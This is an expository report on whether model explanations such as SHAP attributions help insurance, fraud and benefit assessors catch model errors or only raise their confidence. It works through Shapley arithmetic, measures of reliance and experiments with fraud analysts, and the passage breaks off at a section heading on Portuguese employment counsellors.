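# Model explanations in claims and grant assessment: when they help assessors and when they only add confidence

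## How assessors work with a model's recommendation and its explanation

Insurers, benefit agencies and grant-making bodies use statistical models to help them decide who receives money. A model uses the data on a claim or application to produce a score, usually an estimate of risk or merit, and often a recommendation to pay, refuse, investigate or shortlist. In many of these systems, a person sees the model's output but still makes the decision. That person may be a claims handler, caseworker, fraud analyst or grant screener, depending on the employer. "Assessor" here means any of them.

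Assessors are there partly to catch the model's mistakes, so many systems also display an explanation of why the model gave the score it did. An assessor who reads the explanation may notice that one of the reasons is false or irrelevant and override the recommendation. But the explanation may also make the recommendation look better founded than a score alone would, leading the assessor to accept more recommendations, including bad ones. These two effects are hard to tell apart because either can show up in the statistics as an improvement.

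### One claim, from scoring to appeal

In an invented example, a burst pipe ruins a floor, and the policyholder claims the cost of the repair on a household insurance policy. The insurer's software turns the claim form into a row of data, in which the late filing date and the empty repair invoice field count as warning signs. The model gives the claim a risk score of 70 out of 100.

The insurer automatically pays claims that score below 30 and refuses those that score above 90. Claims in between, the review band, go to assessors. The split can be very uneven. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied an online retailer whose system automatically approved 82.1% of transactions and rejected 3.2%, leaving the rest to human analysts. Assessors therefore never see a representative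 sample of the model's work, because the easy cases have already been decided.

For the burst pipe claim, the assessor sees the file (the form, photographs, letters and policy terms), the score of 70, a recommendation to refuse, and an explanation, which here is a short list that includes late filing and the missing invoice. The file can contain information that the model's data lacks. The invoice may well be in the file as the third attachment to an email, which the software that fills the invoice field did not search. A human reviewer can add something where the model's data has gaps like this one.

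The assessor can accept the recommendation or override it. Some employers also let assessors escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, who may call the claimant or do further research. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe escalation as much more likely to reach the right answer but far more expensive. If the claim is refused, the claimant can appeal. Appeals can correct wrongful refusals but rarely correct wrongful payments, because hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received.

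Some organisations show the assessor much less. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a benefit whose first regular payment takes some time to arrive. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, and DWP mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its December 2025 public record of the system, the employee gets no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The claimant can appeal in the ordinary way or make another request.

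This arrangement gives DWP a cleaner measurement than most operators have. Judging by employees' own decisions, the department says the model is around three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk. Employees never saw the model's score, so they cannot have deferred to it. (They may guess that any referral means trouble, but they would suspect the control cases too.) The yield is modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports a letter to MPs in which the department's top official said staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. Blinding also means that employees have to find for themselves whatever weak point the model picked up in a request.

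### What a feature attribution contains

The list on the insurance assessor's screen is a feature attribution, which names input features and gives the amount each one added to or subtracted from the score. The most common kind is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to American insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) introduces it with the example of three people in a kayak. Together they cover 9 km in an hour. Alone they would cover 5, 4 and 6 km, and the three pairs would cover 7, 8 and 7 km. Each paddler's share is a weighted average of the distance they add to every possible crew. The shares are 3⅙, 2⅙ and 3⅔ km, which sum to 9.

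With a model, the features of the case take the place of the paddlers and the score takes the place of the distance. For a feature *i* out of a set *N* of *n* features, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are taken into account. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The whole expression is therefore the average change in the score when *i* is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

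The burst-pipe claim has only two features, late filing and a missing invoice. Suppose the model gives a claim a score of 10 with neither, 20 if it is late, 30 if the invoice is missing, and 70 with both. Adding lateness first raises the score by 10 points (10 to 20), and adding it after the missing invoice raises it by 40 (30 to 70), for an average of 25. The missing invoice adds 20 points when it goes in first (10 to 30) and 50 when it goes in second (20 to 70), for an average of 35. The assessor's display therefore shows a starting value of 10, +25 for late filing, +35 for the missing invoice, and a total of 70.

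When the assessor opens the email and finds the invoice, the model's score falls by 50 points to 20, its score for a claim that is merely late. The insurer would have paid a claim with that score without human review. But an assessor using the display would naturally subtract only the 35 points shown for the missing invoice, leaving a score of 35, which is still in the review band and a bit suspicious. The display doesn't show that 30 of the 60 points above the starting value came from the combination of the two signs. Shapley's method split those 30 points evenly between the signs, and nobody can recover the joint effect from the two bars alone.

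Nobody can tell from the display alone whether subtracting 35 is right, because a different model could produce the same display. Suppose that model gives 10 with neither sign, 35 for lateness alone, 45 for a missing invoice alone and 70 for both. The signs do not interact, so lateness always adds 25 points and a missing invoice always adds 35. The display for the burst-pipe claim would be identical, but subtracting 35 would have been right.

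Software usually cannot run a model with a feature missing, so it has to put something in the feature's place. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017 and that most software uses, fills the gap with an average. As Sheh describes it, the model is run many times with the other possible values of the absent feature, and the results are weighted by how common those values are in the training data. (In practice there are too many combinations, so the software approximates.) The starting value is then the average score over past cases instead of the score of a spotless claim. If one past claim in five was late, one in ten lacked an invoice, and the two were unrelated, the same model and the same claim would yield a starting value of 14.6, with +21.2 for lateness and +34.2 for the missing invoice. These figures also add up to 70, but they measure how this claim differs from the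 average past claim instead of from a spotless one.

The averaging also treats features as if they were independent, which they often are not. Sheh's example is a model that uses age and height. To work out what age contributes for a one-year-old, SHAP has the model score one-year-olds at every height in the training data, including six feet. The training data contains no six-foot one-year-olds, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, yet it still goes into the average. Applied to insurance data, the same method produces many unrealistic combinations, such as a claim for flood damage on the ninth floor.

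An attribution shows the assessor which inputs moved the score, in which direction, and roughly how much, relative to some reference. An assessor who sees that the empty invoice field carried the largest weight knows where to look. But the attribution does not show whether the field is *correctly* empty, because the software would have computed the same +35 from a data-entry mistake. It also does not show that lateness causes or even indicates fraud in this case, since the policyholder may have been in hospital. *CredWise* (2026), a design for assessing loan applicants, rightly treats SHAP output as evidence about the model and makes no causal claim about how borrowers behave. Sheh makes the general point that an explanation which reflects the model but makes no sense in reality is a good explanation of a possibly bad model. The attribution leaves open whether the claim is valid, which the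 assessor has to decide.

Sheh also separates explanations that try to reflect how the output arose from those that only fit the observed behaviour. He puts SHAP in the second group because the software only probes the model from outside. Narrative explanations, the written rationales that language models now produce, also may not reflect how the recommendation came about.

Arguably, an ideal assessor should ignore explanations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, imagine a decision-maker who has the case data, her own judgement and the model's recommendation, and who weighs them perfectly. An explanation would not change her decision, because it only reworks part of the data and recommendation she has already taken in. This is a strong assumption, since a real assessor has not absorbed every field of the file and has only a rough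 idea of how the model behaves. An explanation might help with either. Still, the argument limits where a benefit could come from. An attribution adds no new evidence about the burst pipe. It can save the assessor effort or direct her attention to the entry that needs checking, and the benefit depends on her then checking it.

### Reliance, trust and how researchers measure them

Reliance is how an assessor acts on the model's recommendation. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers judge explanations against the standard of appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

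Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match behaviour. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. An assessor who thinks poorly of the model may still accept its output because sixty claims are waiting. Overtrust is a belief that the model is more accurate than it is. Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, and it can affect even someone who knows how accurate the model is. The questionnaires about trust or confidence that researchers often use therefore cannot settle whether an explanation helped.

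Measuring a recommendation's effect requires knowing what the assessor would have decided without it. Most researchers therefore have participants judge the case alone, then see the recommendation, then give a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. The informative cases are those where the first judgement and the advice differ. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, distinguish four outcomes in these cases: a participant who was right can reject wrong advice or follow it, and a participant who was wrong can accept right advice or reject it. When the first judgement and the advice match, they note, one cannot infer reliance, because the participant may have relied on the model or reached the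 same answer independently.

The rate of agreement alone therefore does not show whether assessors relied on the model appropriately. The following table illustrates this with hypothetical figures. Two assessors, A and B, each judge the same 100 claims, first alone and then with a model that is right on 85 of them.

| Claims | First judgement | Recommendation | A accepts the recommendation on | B accepts the recommendation on |
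|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | right | right | 65 | 65 |
| 20 | wrong | right | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | right | wrong | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 5 | 5 |
| **100** | | | **85** | **85** |

Assessors A and B each agree with the model on 85 claims and change their minds 15 times, but A makes 90 correct final decisions and B makes 70. A manager who looked only at override rates could not tell them apart.

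Two common ratios show the difference between A and B. Relative AI reliance measures how often the assessor switched to the model's answer when the assessor started wrong and the model was right. This happened on 15 of 20 such claims for A and 5 of 20 for B. Relative self-reliance measures how often the assessor kept their original answer when they started right and the model was wrong. This happened on all 10 such claims for A and none for B. Definitions vary for claims where the assessor and model make the same mistake, shown in the last row of the table. The older scoring method that Raees and Papangelis describe counts these claims as over-reliance, while the newer ratios exclude them.

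*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, lists three signs that people accept a system's suggestions too readily, and the table shows that some are better than others. The first is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. Neither assessor shows this sign, because both accepted 85% of the recommendations and the system was right 85% of the time. The second is accepting wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. B shows this sign, having accepted all 15 wrong recommendations but only 70 of the 85 right ones. The third and most demanding is that people who would have been right alone accept wrong advice at a higher rate than people who started out wrong accept right advice. B shows this even more clearly, with rates of 10 out of 10 and 5 out of 20.

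Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the model when the two disagree. A and B each disagree with the model on 30 claims and follow it on 15, so their reliance is 50%. The best possible reader of these files would follow it on 20 of the 30, or about 67%. By this definition both assessors rely on the model too little, even though B accepted every one of its errors. Guo and colleagues point to experiments with the same pattern. People do worse than the model alone, as if they relied on it too little, but most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice.

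They solve this by splitting the loss in two. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. An assessor who followed the model in half of the disputes, and chose them perfectly, would get 90 claims right, compared with 95 for the ideal reader. So A and B each lose 5 claims because of their overall rate, and B loses another 20 by choosing cases poorly. (The calculation generously assumes that the files hold enough information to settle every dispute.) The two losses need different remedies. Telling staff how accurate the model is may correct their overall rate, but an explanation is useful mainly if it reduces discrimination loss.

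Claims offices rarely have the data for any of this, because the assessor usually sees the file and the recommendation together and nobody records a first judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues concentrate on that simultaneous arrangement for this reason, and also because people who commit to an answer first may cling to it, so the two-step procedure can misrepresent ordinary work. Laboratory participants are also seldom assessors. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices.

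Researchers can do without the first judgement by comparing groups. They give some assessors the recommendation alone and others the recommendation with its explanation, on cases where the right answer is known, and compare how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. The comparison group needs the recommendation because, if it has only the file, any difference may be due to the model's score rather than the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within a single decision by revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages. It does this because it remains unclear whether explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction itself or mainly affect how confident people feel.

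### The arithmetic of persuasion

In such a comparison, assessors who see explanations could make more correct decisions even if the explanations did not help them spot the model's errors. For yes/no decisions, a little algebra shows why.

Let *p* be the model's accuracy on the cases in question. Let *r*<sub>c</sub> be the rate at which assessors agree with the model when it is correct, and *r*<sub>i</sub> the rate at which they agree when it is incorrect. An assessor makes a correct decision either by agreeing with a correct recommendation or by rejecting an incorrect one, so

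$$\text{accuracy}=p\,r_c+(1-p)(1-r_i)$$

Now suppose that the explanation is merely persuasive. It makes assessors more willing to agree by the same amount *d* whether the model is right or wrong, and they become no better at telling the difference. The first term rises by *pd* and the second falls by (1−*p*)*d*. The net change in accuracy is

$$pd-(1-p)d=d(2p-1)$$

which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time.

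The numbers in this example are again invented. An office handles 1,000 claims with a model that is 85% accurate, so 850 recommendations are right and 150 are wrong. Without explanations, the assessors agree with 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. They decide 765 claims correctly by agreeing and 60 by overriding, for a total of 825. The office then adds explanations, which raise both agreement rates by four percentage points. The assessors now decide 799 claims correctly by agreeing and 54 by overriding, for a total of 853. They make 28 more correct decisions overall, but the number of model errors they catch falls from 60 to 54.

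The model alone would have scored 850. Before the change, assessors working with the model scored lower than that, and now they score slightly higher. Researchers call the second result complementarity, and many treat it as proof that human review is worth having. The office achieved it solely by getting assessors to interfere less.

A second explanation works as its designers intended. Assessors still agree with 90% of the right recommendations, but they now catch 88 of the 150 errors instead of 60. That gives 765 plus 88 correct decisions, again 853, so a report that gave only overall accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good. Schoeffer and colleagues show the general problem with a model that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who follows it in 7 out of 10. The person makes 4, 6, 8 or 10 correct decisions, depending on which seven recommendations they follow. For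 people who cannot tell good advice from bad, expected accuracy rises steadily as they accept more recommendations. The 2023 conference version, Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, describes this as adhering "blindly", because people do better on average without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In the same framework, an assessor who accepts fewer than 80% of the recommendations from a 90% accurate model will do worse than the model, however well they choose which ones to override.

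If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, persuasion is still useful. In the illustration, it prevents 34 cases in which an assessor would have overridden good advice and lets through 6 more of the model's errors, a net gain of 28 right decisions. But the harms are seldom equal, and persuasion does more harm than good once an uncaught model error is more than about five and two-thirds times as harmful as a mistaken override (in general, *p*/(1−*p*) times). When an assessor overrides a correct refusal, the insurer pays for a floor it didn't owe. Accepting a wrong refusal may leave a household without money it was owed, and if the model makes the same mistake on every claim of that type, the assessor was the person best placed to notice.

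The gain also depends on *p*, the model's accuracy on the cases that assessors see. Automatic approval and refusal have removed the claims about which the model was most certain, so accuracy inside the review band tends to be lower than the vendor's advertised figure and can approach one half. At *p* = 0.5 the factor 2*p*−1 is zero. With 500 right and 500 wrong recommendations and the same rates of agreement as before, assessors make 650 correct decisions both before and after the four-point rise, but they catch 180 of the model's errors instead of 200. Below one half, extra agreement makes decisions worse. A middling score does not necessarily mean even odds, though. In the retailer's review band only about 15% of transactions were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been right about 85% of the time. The organisation has to measure the accuracy of its recommendations inside the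 band before it can tell what extra agreement is worth.

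## Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Few experiments on explanations use people doing their own job. Two that do were run at the online retailer whose review band appeared in the previous section. Both used the same three professional fraud analysts and the retailer's production fraud model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each doubtful transaction, an analyst reviews the addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history, then approves or declines the sale.

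The first experiment, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used 1,300 past transactions from the review band. The analysts judged 200 of them from the transaction data alone, 200 from the data and the model's score, and 900 from the data, the score and a feature attribution. Three software methods supplied the attributions, for 300 transactions each. SHAP computes Shapley values, TreeInterpreter calculates each feature's contribution from the decision trees, and LIME fits a simple model to the fraud model's output on thousands of altered copies of the transaction. For all three methods, analysts saw the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

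The analysts were right on 62.0% of transactions with the data alone and 51.0% when they also had the score. The researchers had chosen the sample so that half the transactions were fraudulent, which means random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. When the analysts had an explanation as well, accuracy was between 56.5% (TreeInterpreter) and 59.7% (SHAP). The score also cut the average decision time from about 60 seconds to 45, and with explanations it was between 43 and 50 seconds.

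There is only weak evidence that the explanations helped analysts recover from the score's negative effect, since none of the three methods was significantly better than the score alone. The evidence that the score had a negative effect is only a little stronger. The drop from 62% to 51% had a *p*-value of 0.08, which is significant under the study's 10% threshold but not under the more usual 5%.

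The methods also produced different explanations for the same scores. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half. One feature appeared in nearly 90% of LIME's explanations. An analyst's idea of why a transaction looked risky therefore depended heavily on which method the retailer used.

### Counting mistakes in money

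Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in a setting closer to the analysts' normal work. They restored the band's real fraud rate of about 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful transactions, and used 500 transactions for each condition. They also stopped using accuracy as the main measure, because some mistakes cost a retailer more than others.

Their measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer:

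$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_i\bigl[b_i(\beta+\delta\lambda)+m_i\alpha\bigr]v_i}{\sum_i g_i(1+\lambda)v_i}$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value of order *i*. The indicator *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the order is genuine, *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the analyst blocked a genuine order, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the analyst let a fraud through; each is 0 otherwise. Blocking a genuine order loses the sale with probability β and the customer with probability δ. The customer's future business is worth λ times the order's value, and a missed fraud costs α times that value.

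The researchers set λ at 3, β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and the cost α at 3, based on sales records and what the analysts told them. A genuine $100 order is then worth $400 to the retailer, $100 now and $300 later. Blocking it costs an expected $80, which is half of the $100 plus a tenth of the $300. Letting through a $100 fraud costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

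Under this measure, the more accurate of two analysts can lose more money. Suppose each reviews 20 orders of $100, three of them fraudulent. One analyst misses two frauds and blocks two genuine orders, which gives 80% accuracy and a loss of $760 out of a possible $6,800, or 11.2%. The other misses one fraud and blocks four genuine orders, which gives 75% accuracy and a loss of $620, or 9.1%.

The results for the seven conditions were as follows. Escalated transactions count as correctly decided, but each adds ten minutes to the decision time.

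| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (PDR) | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
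| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss. If fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, approving every order would have lost the retailer about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. Yet approving every order would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than all seven of the analysts' accuracy figures.

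None of the differences in PDR between conditions were statistically significant. This remained true when the researchers tried other values for the costs, including a missed fraud costing from one to six times the order's value.

### Slower decisions and more confidence

The score by itself made the analysts faster and, in this experiment, more accurate. Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. The analysts escalated 3.7 fewer transactions per hundred, and at ten minutes each that accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per transaction. Accuracy rose because they blocked fewer genuine orders. They caught about half the frauds with or without the score, which is why the gain in accuracy hardly shows up in the revenue figures.

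Adding an explanation slowed the analysts further, by 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. LIME added 6 seconds, which could be chance. The researchers found no significant improvement in revenue, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions. Analysts caught 38% to 41% of frauds with explanations, compared with 49% with the score alone. There were only about 75 frauds in each condition, so the gap is six to eight frauds and may well be noise. Still, the results show no sign that explanations helped analysts find fraud they would otherwise have missed.

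The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. After each decision they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave a 5, meaning they were sure, to 12% of decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. This rose to 27% with SHAP explanations, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The researchers reported statistically significant rises for TreeInterpreter and LIME, but not for SHAP. The analysts also rated the quality of the information as high on 60% to 68% of transactions with explanations, compared with 54% without.

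Analysts were most confident when using LIME, which also had the largest revenue loss. That loss was not significantly different from the losses in the other conditions, so the result does not show that LIME is harmful. But a manager who chose between the methods by asking the analysts how sure they felt would have picked the one with the largest loss.

The added confidence may not have changed what analysts did. The researchers had predicted fewer escalations with explanations, because an analyst who is sure of a decision should have less reason to escalate, but they found no significant change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations can make professionals more confident without making them better at the task, but it does not show that the extra confidence caused mistakes.

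### Random and irrelevant explanations

Just by being on the screen, an explanation might encourage an analyst to take a second look or make the system seem sophisticated. To separate these effects from those of the explanations' content, Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebos in the same format as the real attributions. One listed features picked at random from the model's data. The other listed details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp, the last two digits of the buyer's IP address, or whether the amount contained a 4.

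The analysts did about as well with the placebos as with real explanations. Revenue losses with the placebos were 9.0% and 9.7%, within the range of the other conditions. If the real attributions had been directing analysts to the decisive evidence, replacing them with irrelevant features such as the number of cents in the price should have made decisions worse. The researchers did not detect this effect, although the analysts caught only 30% of frauds with the irrelevant features, the lowest rate in the experiment.

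The analysts noticed that something was wrong. Their confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone, and they rated the quality of the information below that of the plain transaction data, even though they still had that data and the score. So the plausibility of the reasons seems to have affected the analysts' confidence but not the quality of their decisions.

The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones and seem to have ignored the bad ones, but recognising the good ones did not measurably help them. A plausible explanation may mostly repeat what a professional has already seen in the transaction. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score, too, may pick up the same signals as the analysts do.

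Interviews after the experiment showed that the three analysts used the explanations differently. One used them to find parts of the data that deserved a closer look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read each explanation carefully and double-checked it. At least some of this checking may have been more thorough than in live work, which could explain part of the slowdown. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the file, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

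### Why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other

When the same analysts saw the score, their accuracy fell by 11 points in the first experiment and rose by nearly 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's design, especially its artificial fraud rate.

The fraud rate explains part of the first experiment's results. Analysts who expect most transactions to be genuine will approve most of them, which lowers their accuracy in a sample where half are fraudulent. With the data alone, analysts in the first experiment caught only 36% of frauds and wrongly blocked 16% of genuine orders. In a band with 15% fraud, the same rates would give an accuracy of 77%, almost exactly what the second experiment measured. The conditions with explanations convert to 78% to 80%, which is above the data alone instead of below it.

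Even after the conversion, analysts who saw the score without an explanation would have been right only 72% of the time, five points below their result with the data alone. Either the fraud rate changed how the analysts behaved, or something else affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that a sample with far more fraud than the analysts were used to may have upset their judgement. Chance could also explain the result, because the first experiment had only 200 transactions in each of the two conditions. Practice may have helped in the second experiment, since the analysts had by then reviewed hundreds of transactions with scores.

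The second result deserves more weight because it comes from larger samples and a realistic fraud rate, but it concerns the benefit of the score. The two experiments agree more than they seem to about the benefit of explanations, since neither found a statistically significant improvement in accuracy over the score alone.

### What three analysts can establish

The study included all of the retailer's analysts, but there were only three, which is a small basis for any general claim. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomised the transactions instead of the people, and checked that differences between the analysts did not account for the results. This is a reasonable way to measure how these three analysts used these tools, but it cannot show, for example, whether less experienced staff would benefit more.

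The order of the conditions is a bigger problem. The analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score, then with each explanation in turn, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos, so any improvement from practice is mixed up with the effect of the display. The researchers think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, which would explain why they were faster with random features than with SHAP. Practice might also have raised their confidence, but practice alone would not explain why confidence fell again with the placebos.

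The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a two-point improvement in accuracy, which would be worth having in a large claims office. With 500 transactions in each condition and accuracy around 82%, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way.

The experiment also did not test whether explanations help analysts catch errors when the model is confidently wrong, which is where they may be more useful. The analysts saw only transactions in the review band, where the model's score indicates uncertainty, and they received no recommendation to approve or decline, so they had no definite model decision to accept or override. The experiment covered only feature attributions, and the analysts got no feedback on their decisions, although in their normal work they regularly learn about cases they got wrong.

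### Judging alerts and goodwill claims

The earlier *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) did ask people to catch a model's errors. Participants saw cases that a model had flagged and judged whether each alert was correct. The 159 participants were mainly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and the tasks were simplified. In the first of two experiments, 102 undergraduates judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using five facts about each person and the model's confidence score. They judged each case first without a SHAP explanation and then with one.

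Participants were right 59% of the time without the explanation and 61% with it. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, but it comes from students doing a task with only five features. Participants may also have stuck with their first answers, which would hide some of the explanation's benefit.

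In the second experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged alerts about pupils' mathematics results. Each case had 13 features, and each participant saw it only once, with or without a SHAP explanation. Again the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, but the estimate was so imprecise that explanations could have halved or doubled the odds of a correct answer.

The explanations changed what participants wrote about the cases. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people who saw no explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a SHAP explanation that gave absences a large weight. The explanations evidently directed participants' attention, but did not make them better at spotting false alerts. Some participants also treated an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was right, although an explanation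 can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

Car-warranty departments offer a closer parallel to insurance claims. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines goodwill requests at BMW, in which a dealer asks the manufacturer to contribute to a repair that the warranty does not cover. Fixed rules had settled about half of nearly 689,000 past requests, and human assessors had decided the rest. The researchers' model recommends that BMW pay between 0% and 100% of the cost, in steps of ten percentage points. The system turns SHAP's output into a short text listing the factors for and against the request.

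The researchers then surveyed 23 people, including 11 users of the model's recommendations. The others had built the system or had an interest in auditing it. The typical respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, that they could finish the task faster with it, and that they would follow the suggested contribution because of it. But Haas and colleagues did not measure the quality or speed of anyone's decisions or include a comparison group without explanations. Following a suggestion because of its explanation helps only if the suggestion is right, and respondents would have given the same answer if the explanation had been merely persuasive.

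Decision quality would have been hard to measure in any case, because BMW has no legal duty to pay these claims and there is no correct percentage to check a decision against. The model imitates assessors' past decisions, so even perfect agreement with the records would show consistency, not necessarily good judgement. To find out whether explanations help, an insurer would need cases with independently established answers, for example from a careful second review.

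In the same study, the researchers tested the explanations by making tiny changes to requests, such as adding a month to the car's age. The recommendation almost never changed, and the two most important features seldom did, but the list of the five most important features changed in about half of the cases. An assessor who gives weight to the fourth or fifth reason may therefore be relying on noise. Haas and colleagues also warn that more trust could lead to over-reliance, and propose monitoring the decisions for signs of it.

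### Newer tests

The most direct follow-up is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several researchers from Feedzai, the fraud-detection company that took part in both retailer experiments. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases covered card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw the model's score with either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how the software fills in a missing feature. The researchers randomised the conditions, avoiding the fixed order that weakens the retailer experiment.

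None of the eight versions of the explanation significantly improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, with no clear pattern. However, confidence tended to rise. The three versions with the largest effects multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.49 to 1.58. At 1.58, a reviewer who would have been strongly confident about half of their decisions without an explanation would be strongly confident about 61% of them. Some other versions had almost no effect on confidence, so the rise depends on how the software computes the explanation.

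Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that participants were much less likely to be right when the model's score was further from the truth. This could mean that they relied on the model when it was wrong, or that cases a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Either way, having explanations produced no measurable overall gain. The estimates pool the five professionals with everyone else, so they cannot show whether explanations work differently for experts.

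Recent experiments outside fraud detection mostly point the same way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 48.8% after seeing both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation added nothing to the gain from the prediction, but it did make participants more confident. That might matter because participants who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation, which can help people resist bad advice but can also keep them from correcting a mistake.

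Written rationales do not appear to solve the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model and found no significant effect on accuracy. Mean confidence in wrong predictions was 3.46 without any supporting information and 3.90 with both the explanation and the structured data behind it. Adding the explanation did not significantly raise confidence beyond the increase the data had already produced.

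However, explanations do not always change people's confidence. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) measured confidence before and after people saw explanations of forecasts about business processes, and found no significant change for any style of explanation. Its results also hint that lists of important features may make people less willing to agree with a model when its accuracy is low.

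## Employment counsellors in Portugal and Sweden

In a field experiment at Portugal's public employment service, counsellors, unlike the retailer's fraud analysts, got a recommendation that they could accept or override. Some also saw an explanation of the recommendation. The researchers could later compare each decision with what happened to the jobseeker.

When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor has to rate that person's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) as low, medium or high. The researchers say only that the employment service they studied is in the European Union, but the counsellors' screens were in Portuguese, which suggests it is in Portugal. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a tool for assessing this risk at Portugal's national employment agency, where counsellors also assign people to help such as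 retraining.

From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres used a new model for this task. It combined many decision trees and used 95 features of the candidate and the job centre. At three randomly chosen centres, the 79 counsellors saw the model's rating and a SHAP list of six features. For a high rating, the list showed the six features that had raised the risk most; for a low rating, the six that had lowered it most; and for a medium rating, three of each. The 77 counsellors at the other centres saw the rating without the list.

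Counsellors then kept the rating or replaced it with their own, and recorded their confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar reasons

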